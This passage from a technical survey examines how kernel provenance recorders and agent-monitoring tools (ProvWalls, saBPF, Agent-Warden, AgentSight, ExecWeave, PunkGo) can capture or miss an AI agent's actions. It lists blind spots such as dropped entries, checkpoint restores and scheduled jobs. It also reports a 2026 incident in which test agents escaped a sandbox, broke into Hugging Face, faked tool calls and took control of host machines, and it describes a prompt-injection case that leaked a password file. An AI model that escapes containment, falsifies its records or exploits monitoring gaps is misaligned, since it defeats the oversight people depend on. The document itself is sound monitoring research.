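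A kernel recorder has the same problem with entries it loses before hashing them. If the buffer overflows and the read of customers.csv never reaches the recorder, the recorder builds a valid chain from the other five entries. The hook could number each entry before it enters the buffer, so that a reader who saw entry 2 followed by entry 4 would know one was missing. She still wouldn't know what it contained, so to keep flow completeness she would have to assume that any process running at the time could have read or written anything it had access to. With 50 processes and 1,000 accessible files, one missing entry leaves up to 50,000 possible reads.

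Speed is another obstacle. PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, which Zhang considers enough for a personal agent, but a busy kernel can generate a million events a second. A recorder could save time by hashing entries in large blocks, but entries would have no protection until their block was complete.

### Restored checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine's state, which an administrator can restore after a failed update or an infection. Restoring it moves the machine back in time, while the rest of the world carries on. Suppose that the machine keeps its provenance record on another server:

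```
10:00   administrator saves a checkpoint; report.txt is at version 1
10:05   script reads customers.csv and writes report.txt, version 2
10:10   script sends report.txt, version 2, to a client
10:15   administrator restores the checkpoint; report.txt is at version 1 again
10:20   script reads prices.csv and writes report.txt, version 2
```

The record now contains two different files called report.txt, version 2. A reader who treats them as one file will conclude that the current report contains customer data, which is false. The reader will also conclude that the client may have received the price list ten minutes before the script read it. Provenance graphs use versions to ensure that every object depends only on the past. The restoration broke that rule, and no hook ran inside the machine when it happened.

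If the record is on the restored disk, the restore erases the entries from 10:05 and 10:10, and nothing on the machine shows that customer data went to the client. The shortened log is a genuine earlier version, so a hash chain stored with it is still valid. Only a root or final hash saved elsewhere after 10:10 would show that the log had been longer.

Hi-Fi's network labels could also repeat. Restoring a checkpoint that includes the machine's memory brings back the old startup identifier and an old message counter value, so Hi-Fi would give new messages labels it had already used.

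In their paper on CamQuery, the part of CamFlow that runs queries on the live graph, Pasquier and colleagues describe how restoring a checkpoint can defeat access control. Suppose nobody who has read the Coca-Cola recipe may read the Pepsi recipe. A user reads the first, restores a checkpoint from before she did so, and reads the second. She now knows both recipes, but the machine has no record of the first read. Pasquier and colleagues note that checkpoints are a problem for all provenance systems and assume that a machine running CamQuery doesn't use them.

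That assumption is hard to enforce on a virtual machine, because the person who controls the host can restore the guest without any action by the guest. A recorder on the host could log each restoration and give the guest's later entries a new session identifier. The reader would then know that report.txt, version 2, in one session is a different file from report.txt, version 2, in the next, and that anything the guest sent before the restoration remains part of its history.

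## Complete capture of one part of a system

A recorder that covers only part of a machine produces fewer entries, so it needs less storage and is less likely to lose any of them. In *Take Only What You Need*, Bates, Butler and Moyer (2015) recorded one compilation of the Linux kernel and got almost 5 GB of entries. Compression reduced this to 450 MB, but they could not easily query the compressed file.

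An administrator who cares only about a web server could record just the server's own operations and save most of the space a full record would need. But Bates and colleagues point out that this record would omit the helper programs the server relies on and anything else that later supplies it with data. An attacker could also work unobserved in the rest of the machine. Waiting to record a file's history until the file becomes relevant would miss the earlier events. The history of a system library, for example, looks unimportant until someone rewrites the library and the server loads it.

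### Minimal completeness

Bates, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Costs of Trustworthy Provenance through Policy Reduction*, define what a smaller record has to keep. Let H(x) be the full history of an object or process x, and let P(G, x) be the part of that history that a reader can recover from the record G. The administrator chooses a set I of objects and processes of interest. A record is then:

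- complete if P(G, x) = H(x) for every x on the system
- selectively complete if P(G, x) = H(x) for every x in I, while other histories have gaps
- minimally complete if it has the full history of everything in I, and keeps an event from any other history only if the event also belongs to the history of something in I

In symbols, minimal completeness requires:

```
for x in I:       P(G, x) = H(x)
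for x not in I:   P(G, x) = H(x) ∩ (the union of P(G, i) for all i in I)
```

Suppose I contains only report.txt, and four things happen:

```
1  script reads customers.csv
2  script writes report.txt
3  backup program reads customers.csv
4  mail program reads report.txt
```

A record of events 1 and 2 is minimally complete. Adding event 3 would make it only selectively complete, because the backup program has no influence on the report. The minimal record also excludes event 4, which shows where the report went, because the definition covers only where the report came from.

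### Deriving the scope from an access-control policy

When event 1 happens, the recorder has to either log it or skip it, before it is clear whether the script will ever write report.txt. ProvWalls, which Bates and colleagues built in 2017, bases this decision on a mandatory access control policy, a set of rules that an administrator controls and ordinary users can't change. Under SELinux, every process and object has a label, and the rules specify what processes with one label may do to objects with another. For example, the Apache web server has the label httpd_t, and its pages have httpd_sys_content_t. If the rules allow no flow from a program to the server, even an indirect one, the recorder can ignore that program.

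ProvWalls works out the list of labels to record before capture begins:

1. An administrator lists the labels that are critical to the operating system, such as those of the boot files, the system libraries and SELinux's own settings.
2. ProvWalls adds the label of every process that may write to anything on the list, then every process that may write to those, and so on until it finds no more.
3. It does the same for the target application, starting from the application's own label.
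4. It adds the labels of helper programs. Apache, for instance, depends on a program called htpasswd.
5. It adds the objects that no process outside the list may write to.

The list goes to the kernel, where ProvWalls runs as a module for LPM. At each hook, the module makes an entry if the label of the process or the object is on the list. The list for a web server included the labels of a file-transfer server, the Firefox browser and the remote-login program ssh, all of which could affect the web server.

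Bates and colleagues prove selective completeness by contradiction. If the server's history contained something with an unlisted label, that label would have to belong to a process with permission to write to something on the list, or to an object that such a process can write to. But step 2 has already added every such process to the list. The proof assumes that LPM could capture the full history, so ProvWalls inherits any gaps in LPM's hooks.

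The published equations also seem to leave a gap, because they follow permission to write but not permission to read. Suppose a user's program is allowed to write to a data file that the server reads, but not to anything on the list. The equations put neither the program nor the file on the list. Because the server's label is listed, the record would show the server reading the file, but not who wrote it.

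Minimality is also looser in practice than in its definition. ProvWalls records everything that could influence the server, and Bates and colleagues acknowledge that this includes some things that never will.

### Why the policy has to hold

ProvWalls omits events that can't matter under the policy, so an error in enforcement affects the record as well as security. Bates and colleagues assume that the kernel enforces the policy correctly. If an attacker exploits a kernel flaw to pass data from an unlisted program to the server, the record will lack the program's earlier activity. A whole-system recorder would probably have logged at least that activity.

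A legitimate change of policy can have the same effect. Suppose that on Monday the rules stop a backup program from influencing the web server, so ProvWalls doesn't record the program's activity. On Tuesday an administrator relaxes the rules, and the backup program overwrites part of the server with data it read on Monday. Even if ProvWalls gets a new list immediately, it can't recover the program's activity from Monday.

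### How much storage this saves

Bates and colleagues compared ProvWalls with LPM's full record on three workloads:

| Target | Workload | Full record | ProvWalls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighttpd, a web server | 1,000 repetitions of an attack that reads files | 120 MB | 77 MB | 35.5% |
| ProFTPD, a file server | 1,000 repetitions of an attack that reads and writes files | 3.6 MB | 1.7 MB | 54.3% |
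| QEMU, which runs virtual machines | 3 million Postmark transactions inside a guest | 79 MB | 9 MB | 88.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 89% comes from the last result, but the policy alone did not justify that result. SELinux's rules put the guest's process among those that could influence QEMU. Bates and colleagues removed the guest process's label by hand, reasoning that virtualisation keeps guests from affecting the host. That is often reasonable, but whether this record is complete depends on the guest being isolated, which the proof doesn't cover.

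Two earlier figures are even less informative about completeness. In the 2015 paper, a hard-coded filter ignored events with the label of a user's home directory during a kernel compilation. This cut the compressed log by 82%, from 54 MB to 10 MB, which mainly reflects how much of the log came from one task. Bates and colleagues' 2014 report gave savings of up to 74% with a different scope. They recorded the labels outside the trusted set so that an administrator could follow users and programs that an attacker might control.

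### Looking backwards and forwards

CamFlow can limit capture to chosen files, programs or users, but Pasquier and colleagues warn that limited capture no longer guarantees a complete record. They also distinguish between asking what influenced a web server, which requires a record of its sources, and asking what an agent did, which requires a record of its effects. Checking an object's integrity requires a record of all flows to it, while checking its confidentiality requires a record of all flows from it.

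A scope used to trace data backwards has to contain every source of everything in it, and one used to trace data forwards has to contain every recipient. ProvWalls is designed for backward tracing. Bates, Butler and Moyer say its 2015 predecessor is poorly suited to investigating stolen data, because it stops following data that leave the target's trusted set.

CamFlow's "propagate" setting tracks information forwards from a chosen object, adding each object that receives information from one already tracked. The scope grows as flows occur, so nobody has to predict them from a policy. But the method depends on detecting every flow when it happens. If a recorder using "propagate" misses a flow, the recipient doesn't enter the scope, so the record may lack everything the recipient does afterwards as well as the missed link. A whole-system recorder would lose only that link.

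### One container at a time

*Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* (Lim, Stelea and colleagues, 2021) describes saBPF, which limits capture to a container. CamFlow on the host captures the whole system, so getting the record of one container means filtering out the rest.

Linux organises processes into control groups, or cgroups, mainly to limit their use of memory and processor time. Groups can contain other groups. Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, runs related containers together in a pod, and each container's group sits inside its pod's group. saBPF lets a user attach an eBPF program to an LSM hook for a particular group. When a process reaches the hook, saBPF runs every program attached to that hook for the process's own group, then for each enclosing group up to the root. A program attached to a pod's group therefore runs for all the containers in the pod, while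 one attached to a container's group runs only for that container.

Lim and colleagues claim that the resulting data "faithfully records complete container-triggered system activity". Their capture preserves hook coverage for processes in the container, provided that the LSM hooks cover the operations. It doesn't give selective completeness, because if two containers share a directory, the record of one can show that it read a file but not that the other wrote it.

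saBPF's developers built a provenance recorder, ProvBPF, to demonstrate it. They modeled ProvBPF's output from the source code, as CamFlow's developers had done for CamFlow, and also compared the models with graphs from real test programs. Compiling a kernel took 5% longer with ProvBPF and 19% longer with CamFlow, and the overheads on the Postmark benchmark were 16% and 42% respectively. ProvBPF is faster largely because its developers choose what to record when they compile it, whereas CamFlow checks its capture rules as it runs. Programs outside the group chosen for recording incur almost no overhead. saBPF still requires a modified kernel.

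### Agent-Warden

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, take the forward-looking approach with AI agents. Their eBPF recorder starts by marking the agent's process. It then spreads the mark by four rules:

- **Starting a process:** a child inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it switches to another program. All threads of a process share one mark.
- **Writing:** when a marked process writes to a regular file, the file becomes marked. Renaming the file leaves the mark in place.
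- **Reading:** when an unmarked process reads from a marked file, the process becomes marked, even if it has no connection to the agent's process.
- **Ending a process:** when a marked child ends, its parent becomes marked. The parent may not have received any data from the child, but the rule keeps very short-lived processes connected to the rest of the record.

For an event in which u influences v, the update is:

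mark(v) after = mark(v) before OR mark(u) before

A mark is either set or not set, and no event in the model removes it. Agent-Warden sends each link to a program outside the kernel, and that program builds the graph.

Agent-Warden updates the marks for reads and writes after the kernel finishes the operation, so failed attempts don't spread them. This avoids the false entries that LPM can produce, but it leaves a short interval in which a file has received the data but not the mark. If another process reads the file and finishes within that interval, Agent-Warden could miss the flow.

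Cui and colleagues offer two ways of storing the marks. Warden-Hash keeps them in a kernel-memory table that identifies processes by number. Linux reuses these numbers, so Warden-Hash must delete a process's entry when the process ends, or an unrelated process later given the same number could acquire the mark. Warden-Local attaches each mark to the kernel's structure for the process or file, and the kernel discards the mark when it discards the structure. saBPF uses the same kind of storage as Warden-Local, and Lim and colleagues found that looking up a process's credentials was about four times as fast with this storage as with a table.

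The main test followed a file out of the agent's process tree. The agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and had another program rename it. A separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, then ran a program that read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, could not trace it past the file. Cui and colleagues repeated the test 30 times for each combination of two storage methods and two kinds of processor, and all 120 runs produced the expected graph. This shows the rules work reliably in one scenario, but they did not measure how often marks spread too far or fail to spread in ordinary use.

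The overhead test ran 1,000 rapid cycles of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files. On an x86 machine, Warden-Hash increased the running time by 0.2% and Warden-Local by 1.1%, both less than the variation between runs. On an ARM machine, Warden-Hash and Warden-Local each increased it by 3.5%.

Agent-Warden doesn't follow pipes, sockets, shared memory, memory-mapped files or io_uring. If the agent changes a file through a shared mapping, Agent-Warden never marks the file, so it has no basis for connecting later readers to the agent.

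### A job that runs an hour later

The scoping rules give different results when an agent leaves work for another program to do. Suppose a scheduler that was running before the agent started checks a directory for job files:

```
09:00  agent's shell writes /jobs/send.job
09:02  agent and its shell end
10:00  scheduler reads /jobs/send.job and starts process j
10:00  j reads customers.csv
10:01  j sends data to a server
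```

The job's parent is the scheduler, and the scheduler's ancestors don't include the agent. A recorder that follows only the agent's child processes captures the write at 09:00 but nothing at 10:00. Running the recorder longer wouldn't help, because the agent and the job are connected through a file, not through a chain of parent and child processes.

Recording only one process tree can be enough if nothing outside the tree can use the agent's files. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a setup in which each agent session has its own container, and the tool strace logs the system calls of the container's first process and all its descendants. If no outside program can read the container's files, no outside scheduler can find a job the agent leaves in them. The method also assumes that the agent doesn't interfere with strace, although the container's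 permissions would in principle allow it.

| Scope | Does the record link j's actions to the agent? |
|---|---|
| The agent's child processes | No |
| The agent's container, with saBPF | Only if the scheduler and j run in the same container, or in another group that the recorder covers |
| Everything that can influence the agent, with ProvWalls | Only if the list of labels also happens to cover the scheduler and j |
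| Everything that influenced the data sent to the server | Yes, if the record is selectively complete for those data |
| Everything the agent influences, with CamFlow's "propagate" | Yes, unless the administrator has excluded one of the steps |
| Everything the agent influences, with Agent-Warden | Yes, if the mark on the job file lasts until 10:00 |

An administrator using ProvWalls might even have chosen to exclude the scheduler from capture. Bates, Butler and Moyer give crond, the standard Linux scheduler, as an example of background noise that wastes storage.

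Agent-Warden's condition is a real restriction because, with Warden-Local, the mark on a file lasts only as long as the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory. The kernel may discard the inode when memory runs short, and a restart clears it. If either happens before 10:00, the scheduler reads an unmarked file, and Agent-Warden doesn't connect j to the agent. The longest delay that Cui and colleagues report between an agent finishing and another process using a marked file is tens of seconds. They suggest storing marks on disk as extended attributes, which would survive a restart but add overhead.

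Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, tested a similar case with cron. Their recorder assigns a numbered label to each prompt sent to the language model and attaches that label to the files and processes that follow from the prompt. The recorder correctly connected a scheduled job's network activity to the prompt that led the agent to create it. According to Bao and colleagues, AgentSight, an earlier tool, can't do this because it observes only the agent's process tree and otherwise matches events that are close together in time.

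AgentLoupe also passes a file's label to any process that executes the file. Agent-Warden's published rules don't include this step. If the agent replaced a compiled program that an existing job runs, the scheduler could start the new version without reading any marked file, and Agent-Warden could miss its connection to the agent.

Marks can also spread too far. Under Agent-Warden's rules, the scheduler becomes marked when it reads send.job, and every process it starts afterwards inherits the mark. If the scheduler starts 20 jobs an hour and only one came from the agent, 95% of the jobs the record links to the agent are unrelated to it. Having a separate process read the job file wouldn't solve this, because the scheduler would become marked when that process ended. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one, but Bao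 and colleagues have not measured how many false or missing links remain.

If the agent had instead deleted an existing job, such as a nightly backup, none of these marks would lead to the effect, because the job's process would never start and so could not be marked.

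## What a complete kernel record shows about an AI agent's actions

Suppose an administrator records the whole machine and all three guarantees hold: every operation passes a hook, a reader can infer every flow, and every entry reaches the disk. An agent process has been running since the morning and has read 40 files, including customers.csv. At noon it writes summary.txt. Its user asked only for a summary of notes.txt and now wants to know what the agent did.

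| Question | Guarantee that answers it | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Which local files changed? | Hook coverage and delivery completeness | Every file that a process wrote, renamed or deleted, or could have changed through a mapping |
| Which process changed them? | Hook coverage and delivery completeness | Usually one process, but several candidates if they share memory |
| What may the files derive from? | Flow completeness | Every real source, mixed with false ones |
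| What were the old contents? | None | When a process last wrote to each file |
| What happened on remote services? | None | That data went to a service or came from it |
| Which instruction led to the action? | None | Which program started the process |
| Did anything else happen? | All three | "No", for the kinds of operation and flow that the guarantees cover |

### Changed files and their old contents

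The list of changed files can include files whose contents stayed the same. A program may save a file without editing it, which writes the same bytes again, or map a file for writing and never alter it. The list won't omit a changed file unless something bypassed the file system, for instance by writing to the raw disk.

A hook normally runs while the kernel is working for the process that made the request, so the entry identifies the right process. Connecting that process to the agent also requires the entries for program starts. The user account is not enough to make this connection, because an agent often runs under the account of the person it works for.

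The record doesn't include a file's earlier contents. The recorder may log that version 4 replaced version 3, but it keeps neither version. The record can still help someone find a copy of the overwritten version. Suppose a backup ran at 02:00 and the agent overwrote prices.csv at 11:00. If the record contains no other write to prices.csv between those times, the backup holds exactly the version that the agent destroyed. If another program wrote to the file at 09:00, the backup is out of date. If the recorder lost the 09:00 entry, the person would restore the wrong version without knowing it.

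### Forty possible sources

The kernel recorder treats the agent's process as a black box, so it counts all 40 files as possible sources of summary.txt. If the agent used only notes.txt, just one of the 40 inferred source-output pairs is real, a precision of 2.5%. The record is complete, but it doesn't show whether the summary contains customer data.

Running each task in a new process would shorten the list. If the agent had split the same work into five tasks with eight files each, the summary would have eight possible sources. But agents often save notes for later tasks, and if the new process reads notes that an earlier one wrote after opening its files, those files become possible sources again.

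Many agents depend on a language model that runs on another company's servers. The agent sends the model the text of a file and acts on the reply, so the reply is also a source of what the agent later writes. If the service can carry information from one conversation to another, a careful reader of the record has to treat the service as shared state. Suppose two agents use the same account, and each sends the service a different set of 40 files before either writes anything. Any file that either agent then writes has 80 possible source files, even though the agents never exchanged data on the local machine.

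If the machine holds 100,000 files and only 40 have a path to the agent, the record rules out the other 99,960.

### No path in the record

It follows from flow completeness, F ⊆ D(R), that:

```
if (x, y) is not in D(R), then (x, y) is not in F
```

A complete record can rule out a flow of information between two files, but it cannot confirm one. If the record contains no path from salaries.csv to summary.txt, then no information from the salary file reached the summary. The pair (customers.csv, summary.txt) is in D(R), but its path may reflect either a real flow or a false dependency.

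Missing entries most easily undermine conclusions about what the agent did not use. Suppose the agent read 41 files, including salaries.csv, but the buffer was full and the recorder dropped the entry for that file. The user's inferences from the other 40 reads are as sound as before, but salaries.csv now appears unconnected to the summary, so she wrongly rules it out. If nothing marks the gap, her record is identical to one from a day when the agent never opened that file. An unrecorded channel has the same effect, for instance if another program read the salaries and passed them to the agent along a path with no hook.

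A low loss rate therefore can't rule out a particular read. If the recorder loses 0.001% of a million entries, ten are missing, and any of them could be the read that matters. Knowing when the losses occurred helps. If the only gap lasted from 10:00 to 10:02, she can still rely on the absence of a path to any file that was finished before 10:00. She can't do so for summary.txt, because the agent was running during the gap and may have read anything it had permission to open.

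### The agent's own log

The software that connects a language model to its tools, usually called a framework, can keep a log of its own. It covers a different part of the story. If the agent runs a script instead of doing the work itself, the two records compare as follows:

| Event | Framework's log | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | The wording | Nothing that identifies the request |
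| The model decides to run report.py | The command | Nothing yet |
| Python starts | Only that the agent asked for it | The program, its arguments and its parent |
| The script reads customers.csv | Nothing, unless the script reports it | The process and the file |
| The script sends data to a server | Nothing, unless the script reports it | The process and the connection |
| The server stores or deletes something | Only what the script passes back | Nothing |

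Wong and Chen (2026) insist in *ExecWeave* on keeping evidence from the framework's log separate from evidence in the kernel record. A command in the log doesn't prove that the process ran, and a network connection in the kernel record doesn't identify the agent's decision behind it. Agent-Warden, a tool that marks files an agent has touched, doesn't identify such decisions either, because Cui and colleagues deliberately chose not to infer what a prompt intended.

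The kernel handles the bytes of a prompt on their way to a remote model, but the agent's program has normally encrypted them by then. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attaches eBPF programs to the send and receive functions in common encryption libraries, so it can copy the text before encryption or after decryption. A program that carries its own encryption code never calls those functions, so AgentSight would miss its conversations with a model.

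### Joining prompts to operations

AgentSight matches a model's reply to what happens on the machine by following the tree of processes that the agent starts, looking for operations within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and comparing file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with the arguments of later system calls. A second language model then assesses whether the combined trace looks suspicious.

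Zheng and colleagues write that these clues "definitively establish causal relationships", but they also describe the linking as heuristic, which is more accurate. Suppose a reply at 09:00 leads the agent to start a small web server. At noon, another reply leads it to request a page from that server, and the server reads customers.csv to build the page. The process tree links the read to the 09:00 reply, the timing links it to the noon reply, and neither reply mentions customers.csv. A complete kernel record would contain all these operations but would not show which instruction was responsible for the read, and arguably both were.

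Zheng and colleagues say kernel monitoring ensures that no system action, from starting a process to reading a file, "goes unobserved". But their implementation monitors only "relevant" system calls, of which they give three examples, and discards events from processes that neither the agent nor its descendants started. They offer no argument that the selected calls are sufficient.

The AgentSight evaluation did not test for completeness either. It measured overhead on three programming tasks, each run three times with and without AgentSight, and found an average of 2.9%. In one of three case studies, hidden instructions in a web page made a coding agent send the machine's password file to a server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified an attack. In the other two, AgentSight helped explain why an agent kept repeating a failed search and why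 six agents working together kept blocking one another. Like Hi-Fi's malware tests, these cases are weak evidence that nothing else is missing.

Wong and Chen make a weaker claim for their system, ExecWeave, writing that "missing events are not proof of non-occurrence". ExecWeave keeps the framework's log and the operating system's observations in separate files, then joins them in a graph that labels each link with the evidence for it.

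One of ExecWeave's recorders checks at intervals which processes are running, instead of using hooks. This works on several operating systems but misses processes that start and end between two checks. If a process lasts L milliseconds and the checks come every I milliseconds, the chance of catching it should be about L/I when L is smaller than I. Wong and Chen measured the real chance with 30 trials for each combination of lifetime and interval:

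| Typical lifetime of the process | Interval between checks | Expected from L/I | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 60% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 70% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 43% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 100% |

Thirty trials leave a wide margin of error, and delays in running the recorder can lengthen the real interval between checks. Still, the results show that such a recorder easily misses the short commands agents use constantly, such as listing a directory or searching a file. A hook at each program start can catch these commands because it does not depend on how long they run.

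Missing processes can also lead to false accusations. To connect a command in the framework's log to a process, ExecWeave searches a window of at most three seconds for processes whose program name or arguments match. If it finds exactly one, it adds a link and marks it as inferred and not causal. Otherwise, it adds no link.

Suppose agent A runs a short Python script that the recorder misses, and agent B starts a Python process of its own within the window. B's process is then the only match, and ExecWeave attributes it to A. In a controlled test with the true process missing and one similar process present, Wong and Chen confirmed that the rule can produce this error. With a complete record of program starts, both processes would be candidates and ExecWeave would leave the attribution unresolved. "Only one process fits" means that no other process fits, so it depends on completeness just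 as "no path" does.

The remaining evidence for ExecWeave is limited. In one run with a real agent framework and a local language model, it captured four requests and four replies. It also matched each of the framework's three process references to the process it had observed. Three synthetic workloads took between 62% and 409% longer with the recorder that checks at intervals. Wong and Chen did not compare ExecWeave with AgentSight.

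### Completeness of what an agent submits

PunkGo, the system that keeps a Merkle tree of an agent's actions, starts from a sweeping principle. Zhang argues that people have a right to a "complete, verifiable" record of every action an AI agent takes on their own hardware. The property that Zhang goes on to argue for is much smaller:

```
if an agent submits action A to PunkGo, and
    the agent has permission for A, and
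    the agent has enough of its budget left for A,
then the log contains an entry for A
```

The argument is that PunkGo processes each submission in a fixed sequence of steps, and every path for a permitted and funded action ends by adding an entry to the record. This is a proof sketch that no program has checked.

The budget, which Zhang calls energy, limits how much an agent can do. In one test, an agent had 100 units and each change used 15. Six changes succeeded and left 10 units, so PunkGo refused the seventh. PunkGo doesn't log refusals for exceeding the budget or breaking an agent's rules, so a user couldn't tell from the log that the agent had tried a seventh change.

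PunkGo can show whether a person approved an action, which a kernel record can't. An administrator can require approval for certain operations, and PunkGo then logs both the request and the response. Zhang also suggests comparing an agent's reports with its system calls, traced with eBPF. That would reveal actions the agent never reported, provided someone could match the system calls to the reported actions. Zhang regards this as a separate research problem.

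### Evidence from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents reached the internet anyway and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports from August describe the evidence. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research.

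OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare records to work out what had happened on the remote service. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its own investigation showed that an attacker had taken them. It had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. A complete kernel record at OpenAI could have shown that data left the machines, but not what effect it had on arrival.

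To study the agents' behaviour, METR had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised, with over 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its written reasoning. METR's investigators acknowledge several gaps:

- Agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimated that the copy held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the software that hosted the board.
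- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown share ended early. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact ones.
- They found no case in which an agent managed to delete messages or edit a transcript afterwards, but they could not rule it out.
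- They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and could not check all of that work.

The estimate for the transcripts came partly from a test of completeness, in which METR's investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This test is better evidence than an impression that nothing is missing. But even if all 100 messages had matched, up to about 3% of the board's roughly 63,000 messages (not counting files), or about 1,900, could plausibly have come from agents outside the set.

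The investigators also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had arranged for another to run. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, or if OpenAI means that the logs accurately preserved the commands the agents asked for. A hook at each program start would record which program actually ran. But OpenAI reports that agents gained administrator control of the virtual machine around at least two of their sandboxes, where they might have been able to stop a recorder or alter its stored files.

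The agents' written reasoning was essential for investigating their motives, but it did not settle what those motives were. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the software scoring their tasks worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. The same downloads would fit either account, so a more detailed record of file and network operations would not show which is correct.

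An agent's action did not always stem from a single instruction. The agents' initial prompts assigned them a hacking exercise, but they also received requests from one another on the message board, which they may have treated as instructions. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. A kernel record could show that an agent contacted the server hosting the board, but not which message led it to act.

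OpenAI reports finding "no evidence" that its other workloads ran software the agents had planted. This is strong evidence that none did only if the available records would have captured such an event. If the records had gaps at the wrong time or place, the software could have run without being recorded.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events", as Zhang quotes it. The Act counts certain uses as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, so being able to run commands does not by itself bring an agent under this rule. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and overseeing its operation. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs for at least six months.

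Zhang's February 2026 paper gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the EU has since postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

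Article 12 requires records of events relevant to its purposes, while complete mediation covers every operation of the chosen kinds. Article 12 does not require that all of those operations pass through one mechanism, that the mechanism be tamperproof, or that it be verifiable. It also sets no limit on lost entries.

A record can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applicants. A framework log with each application, the agent's ranking and the name of the person who reviewed it might satisfy much of Article 12, even if it omitted every file that the agent's scripts opened. A complete kernel record would include those files but might not show which applicants the agent rejected. However, if a script sent the applications to the wrong server, the framework's log might not record it, even though this is plausibly a risk that Article 12 logs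 should help identify.
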